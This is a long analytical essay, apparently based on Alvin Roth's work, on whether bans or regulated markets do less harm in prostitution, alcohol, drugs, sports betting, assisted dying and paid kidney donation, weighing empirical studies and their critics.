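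Other differences probably matter too. A murder victim's family will go to the police, whereas a drug buyer wants to protect his dealer. The drug buyer also buys every week, so he can find a dealer through friends and stay with him. A man who wants his business partner dead will probably hire a killer only once, and he cannot tell a killer from a detective. The market for killers is thin and unsafe, in the senses described earlier, even for people willing to use it.

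The overdose figures count deaths under a ban, so they do not show how many people would die if shops sold heroin. According to the magazine's summary of his position, which Roth (2026) reproduces in *The Economist reviews Moral Economics*, bans never fully work but generally shrink the market, and whether the ban or the market does more harm depends on the case.

### Counting the harm

Total harm is the number of transactions multiplied by the average harm each one causes, whether to the people trading or to others. A ban lowers the number of transactions, but it may raise the average harm, because buyers cannot check what they are getting and cheated sellers cannot go to the police.

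Suppose a legal market has 1,000 transactions, each doing 1 unit of harm, and a ban raises the harm of each remaining transaction to 4 units. The ban reduces total harm only if fewer than 250 transactions remain. If 300 remain, the ban has cut trade by 70 per cent but raised total harm from 1,000 units to 1,200.

Now suppose that someone thinks each transaction is also wrong in itself, and counts the wrong as 5 further units.

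| Rule | Transactions | Harm alone | Harm plus moral cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Ban, few evade it | 200 | 800 | 1,800 |
| Ban, some evade it | 300 | 1,200 | 2,700 |
| Ban, most evade it | 700 | 2,800 | 6,300 |

The ban that leaves 300 transactions now does much better than legal sale, 2,700 against 6,000. So someone who objects to the trade and someone who defends it could agree on every fact about it and still disagree about the ban.

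In general, if *a* is the harm of a legal transaction, *b* the harm of an illegal one and *m* the moral cost of either, a ban is better when the share of transactions that survives it is below (*a* + *m*) / (*b* + *m*). In this example the limit is a quarter when *m* is zero and two-thirds when *m* is 5. As *m* grows the limit approaches one, so a person who thinks the act terrible enough will support a ban that prevents almost no transactions. Evidence about how many transactions survive can still change the mind of anyone with a moderate *m*, because the ban that leaves 700 transactions is worse than legal trade even for the objector in the table.

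The sum leaves out the cost of police and prisons, which counts against a ban, and any benefit to the people who trade, which counts in favor of the market. It also omits the views of people who object to the state licensing the practice, regardless of how many transactions follow. It is useful for showing which numbers a study should include, but few studies include all of them.

### Alcohol

From 1920 to 1933 the American constitution banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. Illegal sales went unrecorded, so in 1991 the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated consumption indirectly, from figures that tend to move with it, such as deaths from cirrhosis and arrests for drunkenness. They estimated that consumption fell at first to about 30 per cent of its earlier level and then recovered to 60 or 70 per cent. Wartime rules and state bans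 had already reduced drinking before 1920, so the amendment may have caused only part of the early fall.

If a ban cuts drinking to 30 per cent of its legal level, it does less harm than legal sale as long as an illegal drink is less than about 3.3 times as harmful as a legal one. If drinking is at 65 per cent, the limit is about 1.5. Illegal drink was sometimes poisonous and gangs fought over the trade, so Prohibition could have done less harm than legal sale in its first years and more later. Roth told The New Bazaar that the United States repealed it because it had cut drinking less than people expected and had given rise to organised crime.

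Repealing Prohibition got rid of the bootlegging gangsters but not problem drinking. Roth notes that alcohol is linked to more early deaths than heroin, and tobacco to more than either. Those totals could support a ban as easily as oppose one, since the legal sale of alcohol is one reason so many more people drink than take heroin.

Legal sellers do not always displace illegal ones quickly. When Roth arrived at Columbia University in 1968, people in nearby Harlem bet on an illegal daily number. New York had just started a legal lottery, but he recalls that it took a long time to win over the illegal game's customers. They could choose their own number in the illegal game, which he thinks the state's lottery did not allow at first. A government that legalises a trade to drive out illegal sellers has to offer something their customers like as much.

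### Rhode Island's accident

Governments seldom change prostitution laws suddenly, which makes the effects hard to measure. Rhode Island did so by mistake. In 1980 its legislators reduced street soliciting from a felony to a misdemeanour to get streetwalkers through the courts faster, and in the same amendment they deleted the words that made prostitution itself a crime. Police went on arresting massage-parlour workers until 2003, when a judge ruled that selling sex indoors was legal. The state made indoor prostitution a crime again in 2009.

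Cunningham and Shah (2018), in *Decriminalizing Indoor Prostitution*, used this accident to study the effects of legal indoor sale. According to the working-paper version, the trade grew. Massage parlours' advertisements in the main local paper for such businesses rose from about 6 to 12 a week, and prices fell by about 15 per cent. From 2004 to 2009, police recorded 824 fewer rapes than the economists would have expected, a fall of 31 per cent, and there were 1,035 fewer cases of gonorrhoea among women, a fall of 39 per cent. Both figures cover the whole population, not only sex workers.

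Cunningham and Shah estimated how many rapes Rhode Island would have had if it had not legalised in 2003. They used a "synthetic" Rhode Island, a weighted average of other states chosen because it had tracked the real one before 2003. For rape it was about 60 per cent South Dakota, 24 per cent Idaho and 16 per cent Iowa. They then ran the same procedure on the other states as if each had legalised in 2003. Of 42 states, only Arkansas differed more from its synthetic version, and the number of rapes there had risen. By this test, chance would produce a gap as large as Rhode Island's about one time in twenty.

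Lachapelle, Schneider and colleagues (2019), in *Does the Decriminalization of Prostitution Reduce Rape and Sexually Transmitted Disease?*, reject the finding. One of them sits on the board of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, but that does not make their objections wrong.

Critics argue that Cunningham and Shah chose the wrong date, because indoor prostitution had been legal since 1980. This is true of the statute but mostly irrelevant. Prostitution arrests dropped from 381 a year to 275 when the ruling came, and legality on paper doesn't affect a worker's behaviour if the police will arrest her anyway. The critics also point out that chlamydia did not fall. Cunningham and Shah had given a reason to expect this. In an American survey, people who had bought or sold sex were more likely than others to have had gonorrhoea, but no more likely to have had chlamydia.

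Their better objection is that reported rapes were unusually high in 2003. Rhode Island had 36.9 per 100,000 people in 2002, 49.9 in 2003 and 29.9 in 2004, so the fall to 2004 is 40 per cent measured from 2003 but 19 per cent measured from 2002. The economists tried to account for this by averaging each year with the one before and using comparison states where rape had also been rising. Even so, an unusually high year just before a change in the law makes the change look more effective, and the ruling came partway through 2003.

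Nobody knows how legal massage parlours would have prevented so many rapes, either. Cunningham and Shah suggest that some violent men paid for sex instead and that sex workers became safer, but they call their evidence for this only suggestive and note that sex workers are a small share of reported rape victims. The study is good evidence that legal indoor sex work did not make rape more common in Rhode Island, but weaker evidence that it cut rape by a third. The study did not measure trafficking.

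### Sweden, the Netherlands and trafficking

In 1999 Sweden made it a crime to buy sex but not to sell it, hoping to shift the blame from sellers to customers. Roth reports that representatives of Swedish sex workers think the law has made street work more dangerous. Women on the street protect themselves by talking to a man before they get into his car, and men who fear arrest will not stay to talk.

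In 2024 the economist Riccardo Ciacci published a paper claiming that the ban on buying sex had raised reported rapes by 44 to 62 per cent. Adema, Folke and Rickne (2026), in *No Evidence that Banning the Purchase of Sex Increases Rape*, found that his analysis sometimes used different variables or methods from the ones the paper described. When they carried out the analysis as described, the effect disappeared. Their earlier *Re-Analysis of Ciacci, R. (2024)* notes that reported rapes had been flat around the time of the reform, which should have raised doubts. The journal has since retracted Ciacci's paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Sex pay ban paper earns a retraction* (2026).

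The retraction does not affect the sex workers' complaint, because a change in the risks of a small number of street workers, many of whom never report an attack, would barely show in national rape figures. But the retraction does remove one of the few large estimates suggesting that a ban on buying sex harms women in general.

Some Dutch municipalities license sex workers instead, which lets officials inspect premises and look for people working under duress. In *Human Trafficking and Regulating Prostitution*, Lee and Persson (2022) cite several studies, including research on the Netherlands, that link looser laws to fewer rape charges. They also note that illegal Dutch brothels have operated alongside legal ones.

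Trafficking is the most serious harm in this trade, and legal sale could increase or reduce it. Some customers will switch from trafficked women to legal workers, but legal sale also enlarges the market. If 20 per cent of 1,000 sellers are trafficked, there are 200 victims. If legalisation doubles the market and the share falls to 15 per cent, there are 300 victims, although each customer is less likely to meet one. The number of victims in the doubled market would be lower than before only if the share fell below 10 per cent.

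In *Does Legalized Prostitution Increase Human Trafficking?*, Cho, Dreher and Neumayer (2013) tried to find out which effect is larger. They used a United Nations index that scores countries from 0 to 5 on the amount of trafficking into them that institutions reported between 1996 and 2003. Across up to 150 countries, those with legal prostitution had higher reported inflows. Washington Monthly reports that they found the same in a closer look at Sweden, Germany and Denmark, which had changed their laws.

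Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their index is a single snapshot, so they could not follow countries before and after a change of law, and that it measures reports rather than victims. A country that licenses and inspects brothels may find more victims than one where the whole trade is hidden. Legal definitions also make victims hard to count. The Nation's *Should Buying Sex Be Illegal?* describes a Romanian woman in Amsterdam who blogs against what she regards as myths about the trade, and who would probably count in law as a trafficking victim herself.

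The finding may still be right despite these weaknesses. The mechanism is plausible, and anyone who proposes legal sale should expect the market to grow, as it did in Rhode Island. Trafficking does far more harm to each victim than most other transactions do to anyone involved, so even a modest rise in trafficking could outweigh large gains elsewhere.

### When loosening goes badly

Roth writes that we are losing the war on drugs, and that "it won't even accept our surrender". Oregon went furthest toward ending that war. In 2020 its voters approved a measure that replaced criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of any drug with a $100 ticket, which people could cancel by calling for a health screening. Most people ignored the tickets, and the promised money for treatment arrived slowly. After complaints about drug use in the streets, the legislature made possession a crime again from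 September 2024.

Overdose deaths rose steeply while the measure was in force, but researchers disagree about whether it caused the rise. The economist Noah Spencer compared Oregon with a mixture of other states and attributed about 180 extra deaths in 2021 to the measure. In 2024, Michael Zoorob and colleagues found no effect after accounting for fentanyl, an opioid much stronger than heroin, which reached Oregon's drug supply at about the same time. Their explanation seems better, since fentanyl raised deaths almost wherever it arrived. It does not address the other criticism, that the measure made parts of Portland unpleasant to live in.

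Oregon probably could not have reduced harm much, because it stopped punishing drug buyers but left selling illegal. Users still bought drugs of unknown strength from criminals, so each purchase stayed about as dangerous as before, and there may have been more purchases. Repealing Prohibition, by contrast, changed who sold whisky and what was in it. Arrests and criminal records do real harm, and Oregon's main gain was having fewer of them, but few voters noticed.

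Both the law on sports betting and the bets themselves have changed. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down the federal law that had kept most states from authorising sports betting, and more than three dozen have since done so. Illegal bets used to be on who would win. Bettors can now use their phones to bet during the game, on the next serve or free throw, and Roth thinks this makes betting more addictive because a loser can try again within seconds. Legal betting can thus be more harmful per customer than illegal betting, contrary to the assumption in the table.

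Brett Hollenbeck, Poet Larsen and Davide Proserpio compared people's credit records before and after states legalised sports betting, which they did at different times. Several years after legalisation, average credit scores had fallen slightly and bankruptcies had risen by roughly a quarter. The exact size of these effects is uncertain because states chose when to legalise and the pandemic disrupted household finances in the same period. But a small average effect alongside a large rise in bankruptcies is what one would expect if most people bet harmlessly and a minority ruin themselves.

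Betting on small events also makes cheating easier, because a player can simply miss a free throw rather than lose the game. The National Basketball Association has banned Jontay Porter, who pretended to be ill so that he would score fewer points than the number set for bets on his scoring. Cardiff Garcia, who interviewed Roth for The New Bazaar, thought digital records would catch most cheats. Roth replied that the cheats caught so far were the easy ones to catch.

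Roth does not want to bring back the old ban on sports betting, because it stopped neither betting nor fixing. He suggests requiring betting companies to let customers set a limit, say $100, after which the app shuts off for the rest of the game. This would help people who know their weakness, although a gambler who has lost $100 on one app could open another. A limit that covered every company would be harder to get around.

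### Three rules for help in dying

A legislature that permits assisted dying still has to decide who may have it and who takes the final step.

| Place | Who may have help | Who takes the final step |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon, California and other American jurisdictions | Adults whom doctors expect to die within six months | The patient |
| Canada | Adults with an incurable condition and suffering they find intolerable, even if death is not near | Usually a doctor or nurse |
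| Switzerland | People able to decide for themselves, if the helper has no selfish motive | The patient |

In July 2026, Roth expected New York to become the thirteenth American jurisdiction with a law allowing medical aid in dying that August. Kahneman would still have had to go to Switzerland, because these laws cover only patients expected to die within six months. Roth sees that requirement as market design, meant to exclude people who might otherwise have had years to change their minds. It also excludes many patients with dementia, because by the time they have six months left they can no longer make the decision.

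About one death in twenty in Canada is now medically assisted, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in Oregon. Canada's wider eligibility and its use of injections by doctors probably both contribute to the difference, but we can't tell from these figures how much each matters.

People disagree about whether a transaction counts as a harm. A Catholic who believes that assisting suicide is gravely wrong gives each death a very large *m*, and so judges Canada's law far worse than Oregon's. A supporter sees each death that a clear-headed patient wanted as a benefit, and may think Oregon's law too narrow. Both would count an assisted death as a harm if the patient chose it because relatives pressed her or because nobody treated her pain. The number of such deaths could change minds, but official statistics seldom record it alongside the total number of assisted deaths.

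Garcia mentioned stories of Canadians whom the health system had steered towards death because treatment cost too much. Roth offered a milder case, in which an elderly woman went to an emergency room with a broken bone in her back and somebody asked whether she had come for help in dying. She was horrified, and she recovered. Roth called this an administrative error and compared it to choking in restaurants, which we deal with by training waiters, not by closing restaurants. The comparison suits a mistaken question like this one, but it is less reassuring about cost, because a restaurant gains nothing when a customer chokes, whereas a hospital with a tight budget saves money when an expensive patient dies.

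Some doctors secretly hasten patients' deaths where assisted dying is banned. Drugs that control pain can also shorten life, and Roth says that doctors who care for dying patients all know of cases where this was intended. He recalls Australian research that estimated such deaths to be common while they were illegal. Because doctor and patient can't speak plainly under a ban, the doctor may mistake a request for pain relief for a request to die. A legal procedure with forms and witnesses makes that misunderstanding less likely.

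When Canada's Supreme Court struck down the country's ban on assisted dying, it added the argument that a ban could shorten some lives. People who expect a bad death may kill themselves early, while they still can, if they know nobody will be allowed to help them later. Roth thinks researchers could test this by comparing places with different laws, though the comparison would not be a controlled experiment. They would need to look at suicides among the seriously ill as well as the total number of people who choose to die, because that total could rise even if many of them lived longer than they would have under a ban.

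### Persson's licence, and what a trial would miss

Roth usually recommends trying a rule in one place, watching what happens and changing it. His most developed example is a plan for prostitution that he credits to his Stanford colleague Petra Persson. The state would license sex workers after checking that nobody was forcing them, and would make it a crime to buy sex from anyone without a licence. Licensed workers could go to the police when a customer threatened them, and customers would have a reason to avoid trafficked women.

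The plan comes from Persson's model with Samuel Lee, in which a woman who chooses the work needs a price that makes up for its dangers, while a trafficker takes the money and leaves the danger to his victim. Suppose voluntary sellers need $100, and a law against selling adds a risk of arrest that they would accept only for another $40. Some leave, and the price rises to $140, which is enough to keep the others in the market. The trafficker also gets $140, although his victim bears most of the new risk, so trafficking becomes more profitable. Lee and Persson conclude that criminalisation increases trafficking as long as some voluntary sellers remain, and reduces it only once they have all left.

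Licensing alone avoids this, but leaves an underground market for customers who do not care whether the women were trafficked. Punishing all customers, as Sweden does, could end trafficking if the penalties were severe enough, but it would also end voluntary prostitution. The combined plan licenses sellers and heavily penalizes buying from unlicensed ones, so customers switch to licensed sellers instead of leaving the market. In the model, this restores the market that would exist without coercion.

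This result is theoretical and depends on how well the licensing office works. If traffickers can obtain licences by fraud or bribery, victims will work inside the legal sector, and Lee and Persson accept that the plan would then no longer be clearly better than Sweden's. A trafficked woman with a frightened family at home may give an inspector the same answers as a voluntary worker.

Roth would be glad to see Las Vegas try the plan. Prostitution is legal in some rural counties of Nevada but not in the city, which the FBI named in 2009 as one of fourteen American cities with the highest rates of child prostitution. He says the city could tighten the checks if trafficked women were getting licences, and other places could copy the plan if it reduced assaults and disease.

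A trial like this could measure outcomes such as prices, infections and how often licensed workers call the police. But it would be bad at detecting the failure that matters most, because a victim whom inspectors had wrongly licensed would be recorded as a success. To find such cases, the city would need information from outside the licensing system, for instance from clinics or women who had left the trade.

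Small trials also miss rare harms. If one licence in a thousand led to a killing that would not otherwise have happened, a trial with 300 workers would have about a 74 per cent chance of recording none. Similarly, an assisted dying law that worked well for its first few hundred patients might still fail one in several thousand.

Other effects occur outside the place that runs the trial, because customers and traffickers can travel. Lee and Persson show that a law can reduce trafficking at home while increasing it worldwide. They also warn that the same law may work in one country and backfire in another, depending on factors such as how much women can earn in other jobs. Success in Las Vegas would therefore be a reason to try the plan in Stockholm, but it would not predict the result there.

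Slow changes are even harder to test. Patients' trust in their doctors might take a generation to weaken, and no city could test in three years whether shared taboos help to hold a society together, as some philosophers argue. The women who apply to work legally during a trial may also differ from those who would apply under a permanent law, because a sex worker may not want her name on an official list if the city could make her work a crime again next year.

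Some trials are hard to stop. Rhode Island ended its accidental trial after six years, and Oregon ended its experiment after less than four. But a state that wanted to end sports betting would have to give up the tax revenue and fight the companies that now depend on betting, and its residents would keep any gambling habits they had acquired.

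## Paying donors

In May 2026 Roth called for the United States to experiment with paying people who donate a kidney. Almost every country forbids such payment. The case for it rests on predictions that more people would donate if the government paid them, that the extra transplants would lengthen lives and save money now spent on dialysis, and that donors would run a small risk, which the state could insure them against. For anyone who does not rule out payment in principle, the strength of the case depends on these predictions, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

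### What a paid kidney would be worth

In *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of Government Compensation of Kidney Donors*, Held, McCormick and colleagues (2016) estimate the costs and benefits of a plan in which the government alone would pay $45,000 to each living donor and $10,000 to the estate of each dead one. It could pay living donors in tax credits or health insurance, so that people desperate for cash would not be tempted, and could also insure them against later disability or death. Hospitals would still screen donors, and the national network that now allocates dead donors' kidneys would also allocate kidneys from paid donors.

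They expected the number of recipients to rise from 17,500 a year to about 43,000 for five years, which would clear the waiting list, and then settle at 35,000. Their lifetime accounts for one typical recipient look like this.

| | Now | With payment |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a longer, healthier life | $937,000 | $1,335,000 |
| Savings from stopping dialysis | $735,000 | $1,454,000 |
| Cost of transplants | −$145,000 | −$236,000 |
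| Payment to donors | $0 | −$73,000 |
| Medical care afterwards | −$395,000 | −$607,000 |
| Net gain | $1,132,000 | $1,873,000 |

The gain is larger with payment because patients would get a kidney sooner, while in better health, and could get a second when the first wore out. The $73,000 covers payment for both kidneys. Across all recipients, Held and colleagues estimate the extra gain to society at $46 billion a year and the extra saving to taxpayers at about $12 billion. Payment would also prevent between 5,000 and 10,000 early deaths a year.

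The top row is based on valuing a year in good health at $200,000, which many people will find arbitrary. At half that value, the net gain is still $1.2 million, and without the row, each recipient still saves $538,000 in medical costs.

The savings are much more sensitive to how long the patient would have lived on dialysis. Held and colleagues use 15 years, which is right for people healthy enough to join the waiting list early, but Roth's average for all dialysis patients is five. Dialysis and related care cost $121,000 a year in the paper, so a patient who would have died after five years would have cost about $560,000, after discounting future spending. The transplants, payments and aftercare in the table cost $916,000, so the plan gives this patient many more years of life but saves no money. Supporters tend to promise large savings and many added years of life together, but the plan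 saves the most money on patients who would have survived for a long time without it and the most life among those who would not.

Held and colleagues also seem to overstate slightly how much taxpayers would save. They assume that taxpayers bear 75 per cent of the costs of kidney failure, and their totals add up only if taxpayers also bear just 75 per cent of the payment to donors, although the government would pay all of it. They calculate that taxpayers would save money at any payment below $375,000 a kidney. If taxpayers bore the whole payment, that limit would fall to about $280,000, which is still six times what Held and colleagues propose.

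Dialysis is expensive in England too, and the health service there estimates that it saves £24,100 for every year a patient has a working transplant. *A fair exchange*, which argues for paying donors in England, suggests £35,000 each, slightly more than the median full-time salary. The savings would cover that payment, though not the cost of surgery, in about eighteen months.

### How many people would come forward

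The $45,000 is the weakest number in the plan. Nobody knows how many Americans would give a kidney for that sum, because offering it is a crime. The economists Gary Becker and Julio Elías estimated in 2007 that about $15,000 would be enough, by adding up what a donor would reasonably want for the risk of dying, some weeks off work and a slightly worse life afterwards. Held and colleagues tripled that estimate to be safe.

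*Projecting the Economic Impact of Compensating Living Kidney Donors*, a 2022 update by McCormick, Held and colleagues, raised the estimate of the necessary payment again, to about $77,000, with a range from under $40,000 to over $115,000. The estimate of lives saved rose too, from a maximum of 10,000 a year to 47,000. The 2016 paper had started with people on the waiting list, while the update starts with everyone diagnosed with kidney failure. It estimates that half of them, about 62,000 a year, could benefit from a transplant, and that present donations save only 15,000. The declaration that Roth wants opponents to make mentions "tens of thousands" of deaths, a figure that depends on the wider count.

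In an article for the Cato Institute, the same team compared three levels of payment. They assumed that saving one patient takes one and a half kidneys on average.

| Payment per donor | What it would do | Extra living donors a year | Lives saved a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32,000 | Cover travel, lost pay and care of dependants | 10,000 | 6,700 |
| $45,000 | Also make up for pain, risk and worry | 14,000 | 9,300 |
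| $80,000 | End the shortage | 70,000 | 47,000 |

Each extra $1,000 brings in about 310 donors up to $45,000, and 1,600 between $45,000 and $80,000. The jump seems more likely to come from combining two papers with different methods, though supply might speed up like this if many people would consider giving a kidney only for a life-changing sum. At the earlier rate, $80,000 would bring in about 25,000 extra donors and save some 17,000 people, roughly a third of the number in the table. In 2016 these economists thought that $45,000 would end the shortage by itself.

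Saving seventeen thousand lives a year would still be far more than kidney exchange has achieved. Roth told Coy that exchange, including chains and the donors who start them, now accounts for about 1,500 American transplants a year. The uncertainty about supply is therefore a good reason to doubt that payment would end the shortage, but less reason to doubt that it would help.

### Titmuss, Arrow and the blood donors

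Payment could also reduce supply. Richard Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy, made this argument about blood in *The Gift Relationship* (1970). He compared Britain, where donors were unpaid, with the United States, where hospitals bought much of their blood. American blood carried hepatitis more often, because a seller who needs money has a reason to hide an illness. Titmuss also thought payment discouraged people who would have given freely, so a country that bought blood would end up with less of it.

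The economist Kenneth Arrow replied to Titmuss in 1972. He took the concern about hepatitis seriously, since doctors could not reliably test for it and had to depend on the donor's honesty. But he could not see why a chance to sell blood should make anyone less willing to give it, since a market adds an option and leaves the old one in place, and he thought Titmuss had little evidence that it did. The philosopher Peter Singer then defended Titmuss. He argued that people give blood partly because they feel that strangers depend on their goodwill, and that they lose this feeling once blood can be bought.

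Arrow and Singer disagreed about a matter of fact, but economists did not run a good experiment on it for more than thirty years. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) asked 262 students in Gothenburg whether they would take the health check that Sweden requires of new blood donors. They offered one group nothing, a second group 50 kronor (about $7), and a third group a choice between keeping the 50 kronor and giving it to a children's cancer charity. Among women, 52 per cent agreed when offered nothing, 30 per cent when offered the money, and 53 per cent when they could give the money to charity. Men's answers did not change significantly.

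The women's answers look like what Titmuss predicted. The effect of the charity option suggests that payment discouraged them because they did not want to look as if they had come for the money, an impression they could avoid by giving it away. But the experiment tested a tiny payment on students, found the effect only among the women, and ended before anyone gave blood.

The economists Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim studied actual donations at nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives, some of which offered rewards such as coupons and T-shirts. Rewards brought in more donors, and more valuable rewards brought in more still, without raising the share whom staff had to turn away. However, a substantial part of the increase came from people who would otherwise have given at a nearby drive with no reward. The economists then ran an experiment with nearly 100,000 people, offering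 some of them gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15. Larger rewards again brought in more donors. Some people only changed where or when they gave, but total donations still rose. In a 2013 review of the field evidence in *Science*, the three found that 18 of 19 different rewards had increased donations.

This is much stronger evidence than the Swedish experiment, and it goes against Titmuss on supply. But it concerns small presents for half an hour's discomfort, and a payment for a kidney would be thousands of times larger. The size probably makes crowding out less important. Even if payment put off all of the 7,000 or so living donors a year, 7,000 new donors would make up the loss, and the lowest payment in the table attracts 10,000.

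Donations from the dead are harder to replace. They provide about three-quarters of American transplant kidneys, and Held and colleagues say their budget would cover the cost even if paid living donors had to supply every kidney. But dead donors also provide hearts, which living people cannot sell. If paying for kidneys made grieving families less willing to donate, some heart patients would die. Nobody has tested whether this would happen. The plan's $10,000 payment to a dead donor's estate might make families more willing, and a trial that paid only living donors would not test that.

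### Plasma

Plasma, the liquid part of blood, is Roth's favourite example. American companies pay people for it, which most countries do not allow. Roth puts the American share of the world's supply at about 70 per cent. Countries that refuse to pay their own donors buy medicines made from the plasma of paid Americans.

In *Al Roth on Why People Should Be Free to Sell Their Kidneys*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk asked Roth about payment crowding out unpaid donors. Roth called it "an empirical question" and used himself as an example. After recovering from COVID, he gave plasma without pay because hospitals wanted his antibodies. He no longer does, since paid donors supply enough and he doesn't need the $70. He still gives whole blood, for which Americans are not usually paid. Payment therefore drove out at least one volunteer, but the country has no shortage of plasma. Roth expects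 the same result for kidneys if the payment is high enough.

The countries differ in more than whether they pay donors. American rules let a person give plasma twice a week, about a hundred times a year, while many other countries set much lower limits. Roth himself told Coy that plasma grows back and a kidney doesn't. A plasma company can therefore rely on regular donors, but a kidney programme can use each donor only once and would need tens of thousands of new ones every year.

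Plasma also shows that Titmuss was right to worry about quality. In the 1970s and 1980s companies pooled plasma from thousands of sellers, some of them prisoners, to make clotting medicines for people with haemophilia. The medicines gave many of them hepatitis, and then HIV. Manufacturers solved the problem by testing donors and treating the plasma to kill viruses, so safety no longer depended on sellers telling the truth. Surgeons can't treat a kidney this way, but they can test a donor for infections, and weeks of assessment leave few chances to hide one. A donor can more easily conceal a parent's kidney disease or an old habit, and the donor is the person most at risk from that lie.

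### The donor's risk

The operation has become very safe. Massie, Segev and colleagues (2024) found that in the previous decade about one American donor in 11,000 died within ninety days of surgery. At that rate, if 70,000 more people a year gave a kidney, about six of them would die.

Later kidney failure is a larger risk. Muzaale, Segev and colleagues (2014) followed about 96,000 Americans who had given a kidney since 1994 and estimated that 90 in 10,000 would develop kidney failure in their lifetime, compared with 14 in 10,000 equally healthy people who had kept both kidneys. This is the fair comparison because it estimates the risk donors would have faced without the operation. The general population's risk is higher than the donors' because hospitals accept only healthy donors. On these figures, about 530 of each year's 70,000 extra donors would develop kidney failure because they had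 donated. The plan would save nearly ninety patients for each of them, if the estimate of 47,000 is right.

The lifetime figures are projections, since few donors in the study had reached old age. Nearly all the donors had given to someone they knew, without pay. People who donated for money might be poorer and see a doctor less often, so high blood pressure, which damages kidneys, would go untreated for longer.

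Held and colleagues propose insurance for these donors that would replace lost income and pay for treatment, but a donor with kidney failure most needs a kidney. American donors already have some priority on the waiting list. Mounk pointed out that donating would be less dangerous in a country that had ended its shortage, because a donor who later fell ill could get a transplant quickly. The insurance would therefore be worth most if the plan ended the shortage, and an early donor in a small trial would have less protection than a later donor in a large programme.

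### Iran

Iran has paid living kidney donors since 1988. A charity run by patients introduces donors to people who need a kidney, and the state pays for the operation. The donor receives a fixed sum and some health insurance from the government, and usually a further payment from the patient, or from a charity if the patient is poor. Iranians may not sell kidneys to foreigners.

Ahad Ghods, a transplant physician in Tehran, and Shekoufeh Savaj reported in 2006 that Iran's kidney transplant waiting list had disappeared by 1999. By the end of 2005, Iranian surgeons had performed 19,609 kidney transplants, of which 15,365 used kidneys from living donors unrelated to the patient, 3,421 from relatives and 823 from deceased donors.

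These numbers are good evidence that payment brings in donors, but weaker evidence that it ended the shortage, because a waiting list includes only the patients whom doctors put on it. In the mid-2000s Iran performed about half as many kidney transplants per head as the United States, and critics argued that many Iranians, especially in the countryside, died without a diagnosis or a referral. The low number of kidneys from dead donors, 823, is also a concern. Religious and legal objections delayed that kind of donation in Iran, but a country that can buy kidneys from living people has less reason to overcome those objections, and the delay harms patients who need hearts or livers.

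The official price is low. In 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that it was $4,600, and found sellers making private deals with richer patients for more. Regulating the price does not prevent such deals if some buyers will pay extra.

Accounts of the donors' later lives conflict. Javaad Zargooshi, a urologist in the western city of Kermanshah, interviewed 300 people who had sold a kidney and reported in 2001 that 85 per cent would not do it again. Doctors in Tehran who questioned donors much sooner after surgery found that most were satisfied. Both results could be accurate, since the money is new in the first months and gone after a few years. Neither study compared sellers with equally poor people who had kept their kidneys, so we can't tell how much of the sellers' trouble came from selling. No national register follows donors through life, and much of the evidence comes from doctors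 who run the system or openly oppose it.

Ghods found that 84 per cent of paid donors and half of their recipients were poor. Roth told Coy that Iranians still argue over whether their system is good, but that nobody disputes the quality of the hospitals. Iran's successes would be hard to repeat in the United States. Its failures do not show that an American plan would fail, because under the plan Held and colleagues propose, donors would receive about ten times as much and patients would pay nothing.

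### Economists who are not persuaded

Economists disagree about whether there should be a market for kidneys, although the economist Steven Levitt, whom the Cato Institute article quotes, said in 2022 that "every economist agrees" there should be. The Kent Clark Center's *The Limits of Markets?* reports leading economists' answers to a question about such a market. Two of them opposed or doubted the idea without disputing the evidence on supply. Christopher Udry of Northwestern University acknowledged the "obvious efficiency losses" of a ban but still called selling kidneys "a line that should not be crossed". Jonathan Levin of Stanford, whose model of residents' pay appeared earlier, thought a market would probably produce transplants but was uncertain because of the repugnance it would arouse.

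### Roth's change of mind

For most of his career Roth worked around the ban. He told Thought Economics that after his 2007 paper on repugnance, people on both sides of the argument over payment praised his fairness and said they could tell he really agreed with them. In 2018 he was still writing about how to design kidney transplantation "in the face of" laws against compensation. In the commentary on *Moral Economics* that Roth posted, Kojima says Roth deliberately kept his distance from the "strong medicine" of payment.

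Roth's view of payment changed as the shortage grew. When he began working on kidney exchange, around 2000, the American waiting list held about 40,000 people. It rose to about 100,000 even as exchange saved thousands of lives, successes he described to Mounk as "victories in a war that we're losing". In a blog post, *Compensation for kidney donors, reconsidered in Value in Health* (2022), he drew attention to the point in McCormick and colleagues' update that payment could achieve far more than unpaid donation and exchange had.

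Kojima quotes a line from *Moral Economics*: "I think the time has come to seriously consider compensating donors." The line was translated from English into Japanese and back by machine. The closest English version is in *It's time to carefully but urgently rethink payments to kidney donors*, a *Washington Post* article that Roth (2026) adapted from the book. He writes there that it is "past time to consider amending the 1984 law" against giving valuable consideration for a kidney. Both versions use the word "consider", and in the article Roth goes on to recommend experiments. States might try different rules, or the federal government might become the only lawful buyer, choosing donors after long medical and psychological screening and allocating their kidneys without regard to patients' incomes.

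Roth still does not advocate an open market, but he told Mounk that he would favour a much broader programme if a small one worked and the feared exploitation of poor people did not occur. His new position does not need a new moral theory, since he always wanted more transplants. He has changed his estimate of how many patients will die if he waits for a less controversial solution.

### Bills before Congress

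The experiment closest to Roth's description is the End Kidney Deaths Act, which he supports. It would give people who donate a kidney to a stranger, but not those who donate to a relative, a tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years. The credit is refundable, so donors who owe no federal income tax would get it in cash. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2687 (119th) Bill Overview*, a donor who died within the five years would be credited with the full $50,000 at once.

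Members of both parties introduced the bill in August 2024, but it got no further than a subcommittee, and they reintroduced it in April 2025. LegiScan's *End Kidney Deaths Act* (2025) lists 30 Democratic and 18 Republican sponsors, but shows no action since the House referred it to two committees. In September 2026, McCormick's newsletter, *Saving Lives of Kidney Failure Patients* (2026), still described it as before Congress.

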